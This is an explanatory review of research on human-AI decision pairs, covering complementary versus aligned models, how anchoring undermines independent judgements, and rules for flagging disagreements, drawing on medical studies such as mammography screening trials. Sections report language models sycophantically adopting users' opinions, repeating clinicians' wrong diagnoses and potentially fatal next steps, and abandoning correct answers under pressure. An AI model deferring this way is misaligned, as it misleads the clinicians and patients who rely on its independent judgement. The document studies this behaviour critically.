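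Suppose she is confident about 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 450 of those right. She is unsure about the other 500 and would get 300 right on her own.

| AI | Disagrees on confident cases | Right on unsure cases | r | Pair's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her on every case | 0% | 60% | 1 | 750 |
| Differs on both kinds of case | 30% | 80% | 0.7 | 820 |
| Agrees when she is confident, differs when she is unsure | 0% | 80% | 1 | 850 |

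With the copy, she still gets 750 answers right. The AI that differs everywhere adds 70 correct answers, and would have added 100 if she had always followed its advice when unsure.

Amin and colleagues argue that a single model will usually fall short of the 850, because the same internal settings produce its answers to both kinds of case. They illustrate this with simulated college admissions. The evaluators are confident about privileged applicants, for whom test scores are the better guide to ability, and less sure about underprivileged applicants, for whom school grades are the better guide. A simple model has one weight for test scores and one for grades. If its designers raise the weight on test scores, its ratings match the evaluators' more closely for privileged applicants but contain more errors for underprivileged ones.

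Let L_a be the model's disagreement with the person on her confident cases and L_c its error rate on her unsure ones. In the proof, Amin and colleagues use smooth versions of both, so that they can ask what happens when the model's settings change slightly. The cost of making it agree with her more is

trade-off = −(∇L_c · ∇L_a) / ‖∇L_a‖².

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the settings raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reducing disagreement on confident cases increases error on unsure ones. The formula gives the error added per unit of disagreement removed. As the model approaches its best possible imitation of her, hardly any disagreement is left to remove, and the error added per unit rises without limit.

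The theory covers fairly simple models. A model that could tell the two groups of applicants apart could use different weights for each, so the conflict comes from a model's limited capacity or information. A large modern system may be able to avoid much of it.

### Combining two models

Amin and colleagues propose training an aligned model to reproduce the person's answers on cases where she is confident, and a complementary model to give correct answers on cases where she is unsure. For each new case, the system shows her only one model's answer.

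Ideally, the system would choose between the models based on the person's confidence, but this is hard to measure. Amin and colleagues instead show the answer of whichever model is more confident. Each model tends to be more confident about the kind of case it learned from, so this roughly sorts the cases without asking the person anything. They prove that this method loses little accuracy compared with choosing by the person's confidence, provided that the models' confidence is well calibrated and identifies the right model often enough.

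They also calculate a minimum advantage over the best single model, measured as a reduction in combined loss when the system always picks the right model:

gain ≥ (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2.

Here α is her accuracy when she is confident, p is the share of cases she is confident about, and D is the distance between the two models' settings. The term μ measures how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best settings. The guarantee is largest when she is confident about half the cases and usually right about them, and the two kinds of case need very different models. If she is confident about nearly everything or nearly nothing, a second model adds little.

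The test used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five dog breeds and five everyday objects, such as parachutes and petrol pumps. People are usually accurate and confident about the objects but not about the breeds. On their own, people were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
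| Single model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, chosen by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

With the aligned model, the pair did worse than the person alone. The person trusted the model because it agreed with her about the objects, then followed its poor advice about the breeds. The pair did best with the two-model system that had the shortcut, scoring 6.0 percentage points higher than with the standard model and 4.2 points higher than with the single model trained for the pair's accuracy.

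But the two-model system was right 82.6% of the time on its own, so adding the person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and the pair failed the standard of complementarity. Only the complementary model and the single model trained for the pair's accuracy produced pairs that did better than both the person and the AI. Amin and colleagues had also stopped training the models once the models reached roughly human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute. The standard model was therefore a weak comparison, and much of the gain may have come simply from the two models together classifying much more accurately.

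The researchers simulated these joint decisions without live participants. They generated simulated answers and confidence from 4,644 human judgements of 500 images, then applied their own rule for when a person follows the AI. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the rule assumes, an assumption the test can't check.

The rule also has the uncomfortable consequence that the method can raise the number of cases the pair gets right by confirming the person's mistakes. In the 1,000-case example, she is confident but wrong on 50 cases. An AI that was always right would contradict her on those 50, which would lower r to 0.9, and the pair would get 930 cases right. An AI that repeated her 50 mistakes and was right about everything else would keep r at 1, and the pair would get 950 right.

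Under the rule this does no harm, because she never changes an answer she is confident about, but real people sometimes do. If a radiologist is sure that a patient has no pneumothorax, the AI's disagreement may be the only thing that makes her look again, and an aligned model trained on her answers would tend not to disagree.

### Whether people ignore an AI that differs from them

The rule assumes that trust lost on one kind of case carries over to another, so an AI that contradicts someone about petrol pumps also loses influence over her answers about dogs. People may instead judge the AI separately on each kind of case. Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *You complete me*, ran online experiments in which participants identified objects with the help of an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from the same as theirs to perfectly complementary. Participants could perceive differences in the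 assistant's expertise, and the wording of its explanations also influenced how much they relied on it. If people can learn where an AI is stronger than they are, it has less need to agree with them on other cases to get them to listen.

The results for Hemmer and colleagues' complementary image classifier support the same conclusion, since its users gained far more from it than others did from the ordinary AI. Even in MUFASA, controllers accepted more than half of the contrasting suggestions. People clearly resist unfamiliar advice to some extent, but these results don't support the fear that they will generally ignore an AI that works differently from them.

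How closely an AI should imitate its user depends on the task. Westin thinks matching the user's solutions is most valuable where there is no agreed best answer, as in many air traffic conflicts. The system then saves time and effort, and little is lost by doing things the user's way. Where there is a clear standard of correctness, he suggests matching the user's criteria instead, because a system that applied them more consistently than the user does could be more accurate. Diagnosis usually has such a standard, but a system that shares a doctor's criteria will also share any error in them. A hospital that wants to catch those errors needs an AI that uses different evidence or weighs it differently.

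Personal conformance can also make teamwork harder. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, which is easier if everyone solves conflicts in much the same way. Westin says that conformance may matter only while a system is new. If so, an air traffic service could begin with suggestions close to each controller's habits and introduce more of the program's own solutions later. The controllers in these experiments used the system for a few hours at most, so the service would need a trial lasting months to find out whether controllers kept accepting those solutions.

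## Getting two independent judgements before comparing them

Comparing a person's answer with an AI's is informative only if each answered without seeing the other's, however similar their methods are. An answer given this way is an independent judgement. In the 1,000-case example with independent errors, the person and the AI agree on 710 cases and are right on 680 of them, so when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If the person had copied the AI every time, the two would agree on all 1,000 cases but be right on only 850, the AI's own score, and the person's agreement would add no information to the AI's answer.

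People and models rarely copy everything. More often, an answer they have already seen pulls their own towards it, which is called anchoring. This changes some answers and not others, and nobody can tell afterwards which agreements it produced.

The person and the AI can answer in three ways. If the AI answers first, the person sees its answer before giving her own and may anchor on it. If the person answers first, the AI receives her answer along with the case and may anchor on it. If both answer blind, each sees only the case until their answers are compared.

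The last two are easy to confuse. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), for example, defines a "human-first" workflow only by what the person has seen when she makes her provisional decision. The distinction hardly matters with an image classifier, because it receives only the image. A language model receives the whole conversation, so a doctor who types in her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion protects her own independence but not the AI's.

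### When the person sees the AI's answer first

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of how much people defer to automated advice from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave only partial protection, though the suggestions were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real clinic.

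In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, while the other eight entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. A red triangle marked any finding the AI rated at least 60% likely. The AI rated findings just above and just below that threshold almost equally likely, so a jump in diagnoses there would suggest that the triangle itself was influencing the radiologists.

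Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Those who first committed to a provisional diagnosis reported 25% and 40%. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, the radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the answers immediately and 90% for those who committed first. A study of 19 people can't establish a difference that small.

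### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared having the AI go first with having the person go first in a more open-ended task. They recruited 70 US physicians, 39 still in specialist training, and customised GPT-4 with written instructions, without retraining it. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know the source of the answers graded them on a 19-point scale.

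In the AI-first group, 27 physicians completed 108 cases with the AI's help from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians completed 146 cases. They first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. To make agreement and disagreement visible, the system could also produce a synthesis table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The system failed to display the joint analysis in 10% of the AI-second cases.

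| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

Everett and colleagues also give a median of 89.5% for the AI alone, which may be where the 90% comes from. The AI's scores, based on 30 of its answers, did not differ significantly from those of physicians who used it. The physicians did not outperform the AI with either order, so the trial does not show complementarity.

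The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant either, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points. In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the AI's opinion, fell in 12 and did not change in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the group's number of cases.)

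The 75% for conventional resources is the score of the AI-second group's first answers, not that of a separate control group. The group's seven-point improvement is therefore the difference between the same physicians' scores before and after they consulted the AI, and some of it may come from taking a second look at the case. The trial had no group that revised its answers without AI, so the size of that effect is unknown.

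The AI-first group's ten-point advantage comes from comparing different, randomly assigned physicians, so a second look can't explain it in the same way. But one group's answers were finished, while the other group could still revise theirs. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 74%, which gives some reassurance that the first answers in the new trial were not unusually careless.

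### When the AI sees the person's answer

The AI's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it often did not, so the researchers checked 58 cases after the trial, 29 from each group, all based on two of the six patients. They compared the AI's lists from both groups with the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group. The AI had not seen those answers when it wrote its lists in the AI-first group, so the overlap in that group shows how often its lists would match the physicians' answers anyway.

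All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 24% and 52% of cases. In the AI-second cases, the AI's supposedly independent opinion partly repeated the physician's own, so the synthesis table could credit a diagnosis to both when the AI had only repeated it. This also weakens the comparison between the two orders, because the AI-second group received an opinion influenced by their own answers. The trial never tested an arrangement in which the physician and the AI each answered before seeing the other's answer.

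A sample of 58 cases is small, but a larger rerun had a similar result. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave GPT-4o the trial's cases 20 times each, with and without physicians' answers. Including a physician's answers raised the share of GPT-4o's lists that contained at least three of her diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%.

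The 1,000-case example shows the damage most clearly. Suppose the AI sees the person's answer and adopts it in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right.

| | Both blind | AI sees her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 740 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 85 |
| Neither right | 30 | 115 |
| Agreement | 71% | 85.5% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 96% | 87% |
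| Ceiling | 97% | 88.5% |

In 85 cases, the AI has replaced its right answer with the person's wrong one. The disagreements that would have exposed these errors are gone, so the errors are not flagged. The pair also seems to work together better, because it agrees more often.

Lopez and colleagues also tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When they gave the models a clinician's list that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o, the oldest model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no meaningful drop. When the researchers added bad next steps to the clinician's plan, the models repeated an average of 32% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 attempts.

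Giving the models an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis made them include it 20.4 points more often. Lopez and colleagues could not determine how much of this came from better reasoning rather than copying. A copied diagnosis is of little use to a clinician who already has the right one, and it may make her more confident than she should be.

### Why an instruction is not enough

It is difficult for newer models to ignore a user's opinion when asked to. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain why in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user more than the evidence justifies, is part of the useful process of revising answers in light of new information.

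One study tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions, with a user suggesting a different answer from the one the model would otherwise give. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. The model that yielded less to users was therefore also much less likely to accept good evidence. Instructing the models not to defer to the user reduced both deference to users and acceptance of good evidence.

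In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models still followed the user's wrong belief about as often. Trying to please the person reading the answer therefore can't be the main explanation, and telling a model that its first analysis is private probably won't make that analysis independent.

Lopez and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a simulated clinician argued with the models. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when the clinician argued for it, but abandoned a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on abandoned a right diagnosis 6–7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

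The wording of the user's opinion also affects how often models agree with it, in ways that are hard to predict. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to call a cat. When the user said she had settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the models. These choices have no right answer, so the result shows a tendency to agree rather than a loss of accuracy. Many newer models agreed less when the user ended with "right?", but nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

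In the medical experiments, tentative wording had the opposite effect. When the clinician began by saying she was not confident in her reasoning, three models copied fewer of her harmful suggestions overall and recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost. The tasks differ, and a model can reasonably say that either of two cat names is "maybe" better. Still, a hospital can't rely on a doctor's phrasing to keep the AI's judgement independent.

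### Keeping the answers apart

Withholding the person's answer is more reliable than asking the AI to disregard it, and it doesn't make the AI less responsive to evidence later. It takes three steps:

1. The software sends the case to the AI in a new conversation that doesn't contain the person's answer, and stores the reply where she can't see it.
2. The person records her own answer in a form that the AI's conversation can't access.
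3. Once both answers are fixed, the software passes them to a separate call to the model, which prepares the comparison.

The comparison should show the stored answers themselves. If the model restates its answer after seeing the person's, it can still anchor on the person's answer.

The case file can also reveal someone's answer. A referral note may name the diagnosis that a colleague suspects, and a chest drain visible in the image reveals a diagnosis that a colleague has already made. Staff can remove the opinion from a note and leave the findings, but they can't remove the drain from the image, so hiding the radiologist's own answer is not always enough to keep the two judgements independent.

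When a clinician has already shared her answer, running the model several times can limit how many of her errors it repeats. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. But GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions, because every run starts from input containing the same errors, and a majority vote can't filter out an error that the model copies in most runs.

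### What it costs to ask people to commit first

The extra time from judging first seems modest. In the physicians' trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the AI came second and 631 when it came first, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in either order. However, those who judged first gave the AI a lower rating for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2) and found it useful for fewer images (17%, against 36%).

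The more serious drawback is that people become attached to their first answer. The radiologists who had entered a provisional diagnosis changed it in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In those cases, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. *From Evidence to Decision* reports earlier studies in which experts who answered first used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

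*The Devil's Advocate*, a summary from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong of research with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, suggests that advice given after a doctor has made a judgement invites her to compare the two directly. If the advice contradicts her, it can feel like a threat to her professional standing, especially if she is senior and used to deciding alone.

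*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how people handle disagreements with an AI in ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they settled roughly 52% of the disagreements correctly, while always following the AI would have settled about 62% correctly.

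Berger and colleagues calculated that, in all ten datasets, a both-blind order with a second person to settle disagreements would have been 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the effect of independence alone, because the method needed an extra person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases.

People sometimes revise their first answers. In the physicians' trial, 14 members of the AI-second group never discussed a case with the system beyond the required input, but all 14 changed something after reading its response. The physicians received a critique and had to decide explicitly whether to revise, whereas the radiologists saw only the AI's confidence and a red triangle. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered.

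If an AI is much more accurate than its users, showing its answer first may produce better decisions on average, as it seems to have done for the physicians' final diagnoses and next steps. But a hospital that does this has no record of what its doctors would have answered alone, so it can't count how often the AI changed their answers for better or worse, or notice if their own judgement is getting worse. The hospital could have doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer in a random sample of cases and in every case where a miss would be dangerous. German breast screening uses a similar order, with the AI's warning coming after the radiologist's first reading.

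## Deciding which disagreements to raise

Once both answers are on record, software can find every disagreement between them. In the 1,000-case example with independent errors, there are 290. Raising them all would interrupt the person over some trivial matters and lead her to abandon some right answers, so whether to raise a disagreement has to be decided case by case.

### The flagging rule

On a yes/no question, a flag does good if it leads to a good switch and harm if it leads to a bad one. It always takes up the person's time. The software should raise a disagreement if

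q × g × B − (1 − q) × b × D > c, where

- q is the chance that the AI is right, given that she disagrees with it
- g is the chance of a good switch if the AI is right
- B is the harm that a good switch avoids
- b is the chance of a bad switch if the AI is wrong
- D is the harm that a bad switch causes
- c is the cost of interrupting her.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) builds almost the same comparison into a system that learns when to advise. It uses a single probability p that the person accepts contradictory advice. With a flag, the expected loss is p times the loss from the AI's answer, plus (1 − p) times the loss from her own, plus the loss c from dealing with the contradiction. Without a flag, it is the loss from her own answer. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when p × [qB − (1 − q)D] > c, which is the rule above with g and b both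 equal to p. Keeping g and b separate is better, because a flag is worth more to someone who can tell good advice from bad.

The numbers below are invented, with every harm given as a multiple of the harm of one interruption, so c is 1. In the first case, a radiologist has called a mammogram normal, but the AI rates it suspicious. In the second, they disagree about the size of a harmless cyst.

| | Possible missed cancer | Size of a harmless cyst |
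|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is right (q) | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a good switch (g) | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a bad switch (b) | 25% | 25% |
| Harm avoided (B) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Harm caused (D) | 20 | 2 |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 0.72 |
| Expected harm | 4.75 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 25.25 | 0.52 |
| Raise it? | Yes | No |
| Lowest q worth a flag | 1% | 88% |

The AI is probably wrong about the cancer and probably right about the cyst, but only the possible cancer is worth an interruption. Solving the rule for q gives the last row, (c + bD) / (gB + bD). A single confidence threshold for all flags would therefore be too strict for serious errors or too lax for minor ones.

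If the radiologist always accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, and interruptions had no downside, the software should raise every disagreement. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) reports simulations in which constant advice was best under those two conditions and harmful without them. Wolczynski and colleagues ran similar simulations on data about heart disease, loan applications and staff departures. In one heart disease setting, the simulated expert was right 83% of the time and the model 78%, and advising on every case made decisions worse even when interruptions had no downside. A system that used the rule to advise selectively helped or at least did no harm. The simulated experts accepted advice according to a formula based on earlier experiments, so the results support the logic of the rule but can't show how real experts would react.

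### What has to be estimated

An AI can be right far less often when someone disagrees with it than it is overall. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 85% of all cases but only 59% of the disagreements. The drop was much steeper in a study of breast cancer screening. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial system called Vara on past examinations from Norway. About 39% of the examinations with the highest 1% of scores belonged to women with cancer, but radiologists had already sent many of these examinations for discussion. Sending the rest too would have added roughly 4,000 examinations, raising the share discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%. Of those added, 96 were followed by an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next.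 The AI was therefore right on about 2% of the examinations that only it had picked out, not counting any cancers that radiologists found at the next screening.

The Norwegian data also show diminishing returns from lowering the threshold. Extending the suspicious group from the top 1% to the top 2% would add 118 interval cancers, about 12 for every 1,000 extra examinations. Extending it from 3% to 10% would add 348, but only about five per 1,000. A hospital should lower the threshold until the added cancers no longer justify the extra examinations.

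A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the threshold using 10,000 local cases from each of two English screening centres, as it would before real use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

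An alert can also correctly identify a patient with disease but point to the wrong place on the image. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers. The AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who finds nothing at the marked place may well dismiss a correct warning, so a hospital that estimates g should count misplaced marks separately.

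Wolczynski and colleagues suggest estimating how people respond to flags through a practice period in which nobody's treatment is at stake. The expert records an answer and her confidence in it, sees the AI's advice, and then accepts or rejects that advice. If the right answers are known, the hospital can work out how often she accepts correct advice and how often she accepts wrong advice.

When the correct answers aren't known, an AI can only estimate whether a person will accept its suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a study of the programming assistant Copilot, starts from a rule that compares the time a programmer would take to check a suggestion with the time to write the code unaided. In practice, its method relies on the estimated chance that the programmer will accept the suggestion. That chance is a poor guide to which disagreements to raise when errors are serious,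 because people may readily accept advice that is trivial or wrong.

Raising only the disagreements a person is likely to accept can also lead a system to withhold important ones. In one simulation, Wolczynski and colleagues paired their system with an expert who diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone. The system learned to give her only its more accurate and confident advice, and it corrected more of her errors with fewer interruptions than the alternatives did. But if the radiologist in the cancer example accepted only 3% of flags, right or wrong, the expected gain from a flag would fall just short of justifying an interruption, and the software would stop raising them. Getting a second opinion would be more sensible than leaving a possible cancer unflagged. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation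 of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used AI as an extra reader that could send cases to further review.

How disruptive an interruption is depends on how many others there have been. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that offers suggestions based on what someone does on their computer. Its developers first judged each suggestion separately, found that too many still got through, and imposed a limit of one a minute. In a hospital, such a limit would need an exception for grave errors, or a flag about a cyst could delay one about a cancer. Less urgent flags can also be made less intrusive, which is one reason to grade flags by urgency. A system in Kenyan clinics does this grading with traffic-light colours.

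Usage data cannot determine how many healthy women it is acceptable to recall for tests in order to find one more cancer. Someone has to make that judgement, and it should be explicit, since any threshold already implies one.

### Why a large disagreement may not be worth raising

A simpler approach is to skip these estimates and raise the cases where the two answers are furthest apart. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on peer review. An AI scores a research paper on ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. A human reviewer has time to judge only a few of them, and a statistical model combines all the scores to predict the average rating the paper's reviewers gave it. The task is to choose the aspects where a human judgement would improve that prediction most.

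Suppose the AI's clarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is always 0.3 higher than the reviewers'. The disagreement is large, but asking a reviewer adds nothing, because subtracting 0.3 gives the reviewer's score. Now suppose the AI gives every paper 0.6 for evidence, while reviewers' scores range from 0.4 to 0.8. The average gap is smaller, but a reviewer is needed to tell strong papers from weak ones because the AI scores them all the same.

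In the simplest version of their model, which assumes linear relationships, the value of asking about aspect j is

value = β² × Var(H⊥).

H⊥ is the part of the human score that the AI's scores can't predict, and its variance measures how much there is to learn. The coefficient β measures how strongly H⊥ predicts the final rating. If the variance or β is zero, asking the question has no value.

Tan and colleagues compared this rule with "learned agreement", which predicts the gap between the AI's and the reviewer's scores and asks about the aspects with the largest predicted gaps. They used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which reviewers had rated from 1 to 10. With two aspects per paper, the average prediction error was substantially larger under learned agreement than under the first rule, by 0.08 to 0.14 points. With GPT-5-mini's scores, the average error was about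 0.70 using the AI's scores alone and 0.48 using human scores on all ten aspects. The first rule reached 0.475 using human scores on only three. Choosing aspects by importance alone, without considering what the AI could already predict, often did worse than choosing them at random.

Evidence, originality and significance were the best three aspects for every paper. A fixed list would have worked just as well, so in a hospital, a short list of serious findings might work as well as an elaborate model.

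The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it, and a rule based on variation can't account for the value of a check that rarely matters. Tan and colleagues recommend reserving such factors for human judgement in advance. A rare but dangerous diagnosis would need to be reserved in the same way.

The evidence is limited because a language model extracted the human scores from published reviews, and the target was reviewers' average rating, which doesn't measure whether a paper is right. Tan and colleagues also studied which questions to put to a reviewer, not which disagreements to raise with someone who has already answered, but the lesson about size still applies. If an AI always measures tumours as 3 mm larger than a radiologist does, someone should correct for the difference once instead of flagging it for every patient.

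### Alerts in German breast screening

The largest test of selective flags in this field is PRAIM, a study of the German mammography screening programme for women aged 50 to 69. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

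Radiologists could read with their usual software or with Vara's, which added two features. The first tagged examinations with very low scores as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before they began. The second was a "safety net" for examinations with very high scores. The radiologist first read the images without any warning. If she called the examination normal, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. If she had already found the examination suspicious, no alert appeared, because she and the software agreed.

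The developers had set the safety-net threshold to pick out about 1.5% of examinations. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used Vara's software to report it.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after a "normal" reading | 2,233 | 56% |
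| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

For each cancer found this way, radiologists saw about 11 alerts and the programme recalled between one and two women who did not have cancer. Under the flagging rule, the alerts were worthwhile if finding one of these cancers was worth more than avoiding those recalls and interruptions. Most people would probably agree it was, at least for cancers that would have become dangerous.

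The interruptions took a noticeable amount of time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 16 seconds for those tagged normal. If the alert caused the whole 69-second difference between the first two groups, 2,233 alerts took very roughly 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer. Suspicious images would probably have taken longer to read anyway, so the alerts themselves may have added less time.

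Eisemann and colleagues may go too far when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. A second radiologist read every examination and could have sent some of these women to the conference. In one example they publish, though, neither radiologist had seen a 9 mm invasive cancer, and both changed their assessment after the alert.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% increase (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not rise (37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group). Both results reflect the normal tags as well as the alerts.

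More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. DCIS made up 61 of the 204 cancers found through alerts. Treatment harms a woman whose condition would never have harmed her, so counting cancers overstates B. For invasive cancer, the adjusted increase was 0.4 per 1,000, and its interval included zero.

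### When the AI finds nothing and the radiologist does

Disagreements in the opposite direction produced no alert. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal. Radiologists nevertheless sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

The AI was right in about 99% of these recalls, but a flag asking radiologists to drop their suspicion might still be a bad idea. If they dropped it equally often whether or not the woman had cancer, the flag would prevent about 94 unnecessary recalls for every cancer missed. It would then be worth considering only if missing one cancer were less bad than 94 unnecessary recalls.

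Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. However, radiologists saw the tags before reading the examinations and may have looked less carefully as a result. The 20 cancers are the ones they found despite the tag, and the study doesn't yet show how many they missed in examinations tagged normal. In the Norwegian data, 19% of interval cancers were in the lowest-scoring half of examinations.

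### How far to trust the German result

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and their usual software for the rest, which left more suspicious examinations in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues show that a gap of only five percentage points in use of the AI software (61.7% against 66.8%) could by itself create a 13.6% difference in detection.

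The researchers had to change their analysis plan and weight the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI predictions. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so the adjustment more than doubled the estimated gain. A check for leftover bias found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval around that estimate ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The direction of the correction makes sense, but the size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

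Vara funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were radiologists who took part as Vara's customers. Researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and the data are public.

The most important gap is that Eisemann and colleagues could not yet report outcomes for the 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and declined. If 1% of the women whose alerts were declined had cancer, radiologists accepted about 94% of the correct alerts, and declining the others mostly spared healthy women from recall. If 10% had cancer, radiologists accepted only about 64% of the correct alerts and missed more than 100 cancers.

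### Signs of too many or too few flags

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system contradicts its user, how often it is right when it does, how often the user accepts its advice, and what share of the user's errors that advice corrects. Together with reading times and later outcomes, these measures may indicate whether the threshold for raising disagreements is wrong.

| Measure | Too many flags | Too few flags | PRAIM |
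|---|---|---|---|
| Flags shown per 1,000 cases | High | Low | 8.6 |
| Flags accepted | Few, and falling | Nearly all | 48% |
| Flags that led to a confirmed error | Few | Nearly all | 9% |
| Time spent on flagged cases | Short, and falling | Long | Median 99 seconds |
| Errors discovered later | Many flagged but dismissed | Many just below the threshold | Not yet reported |

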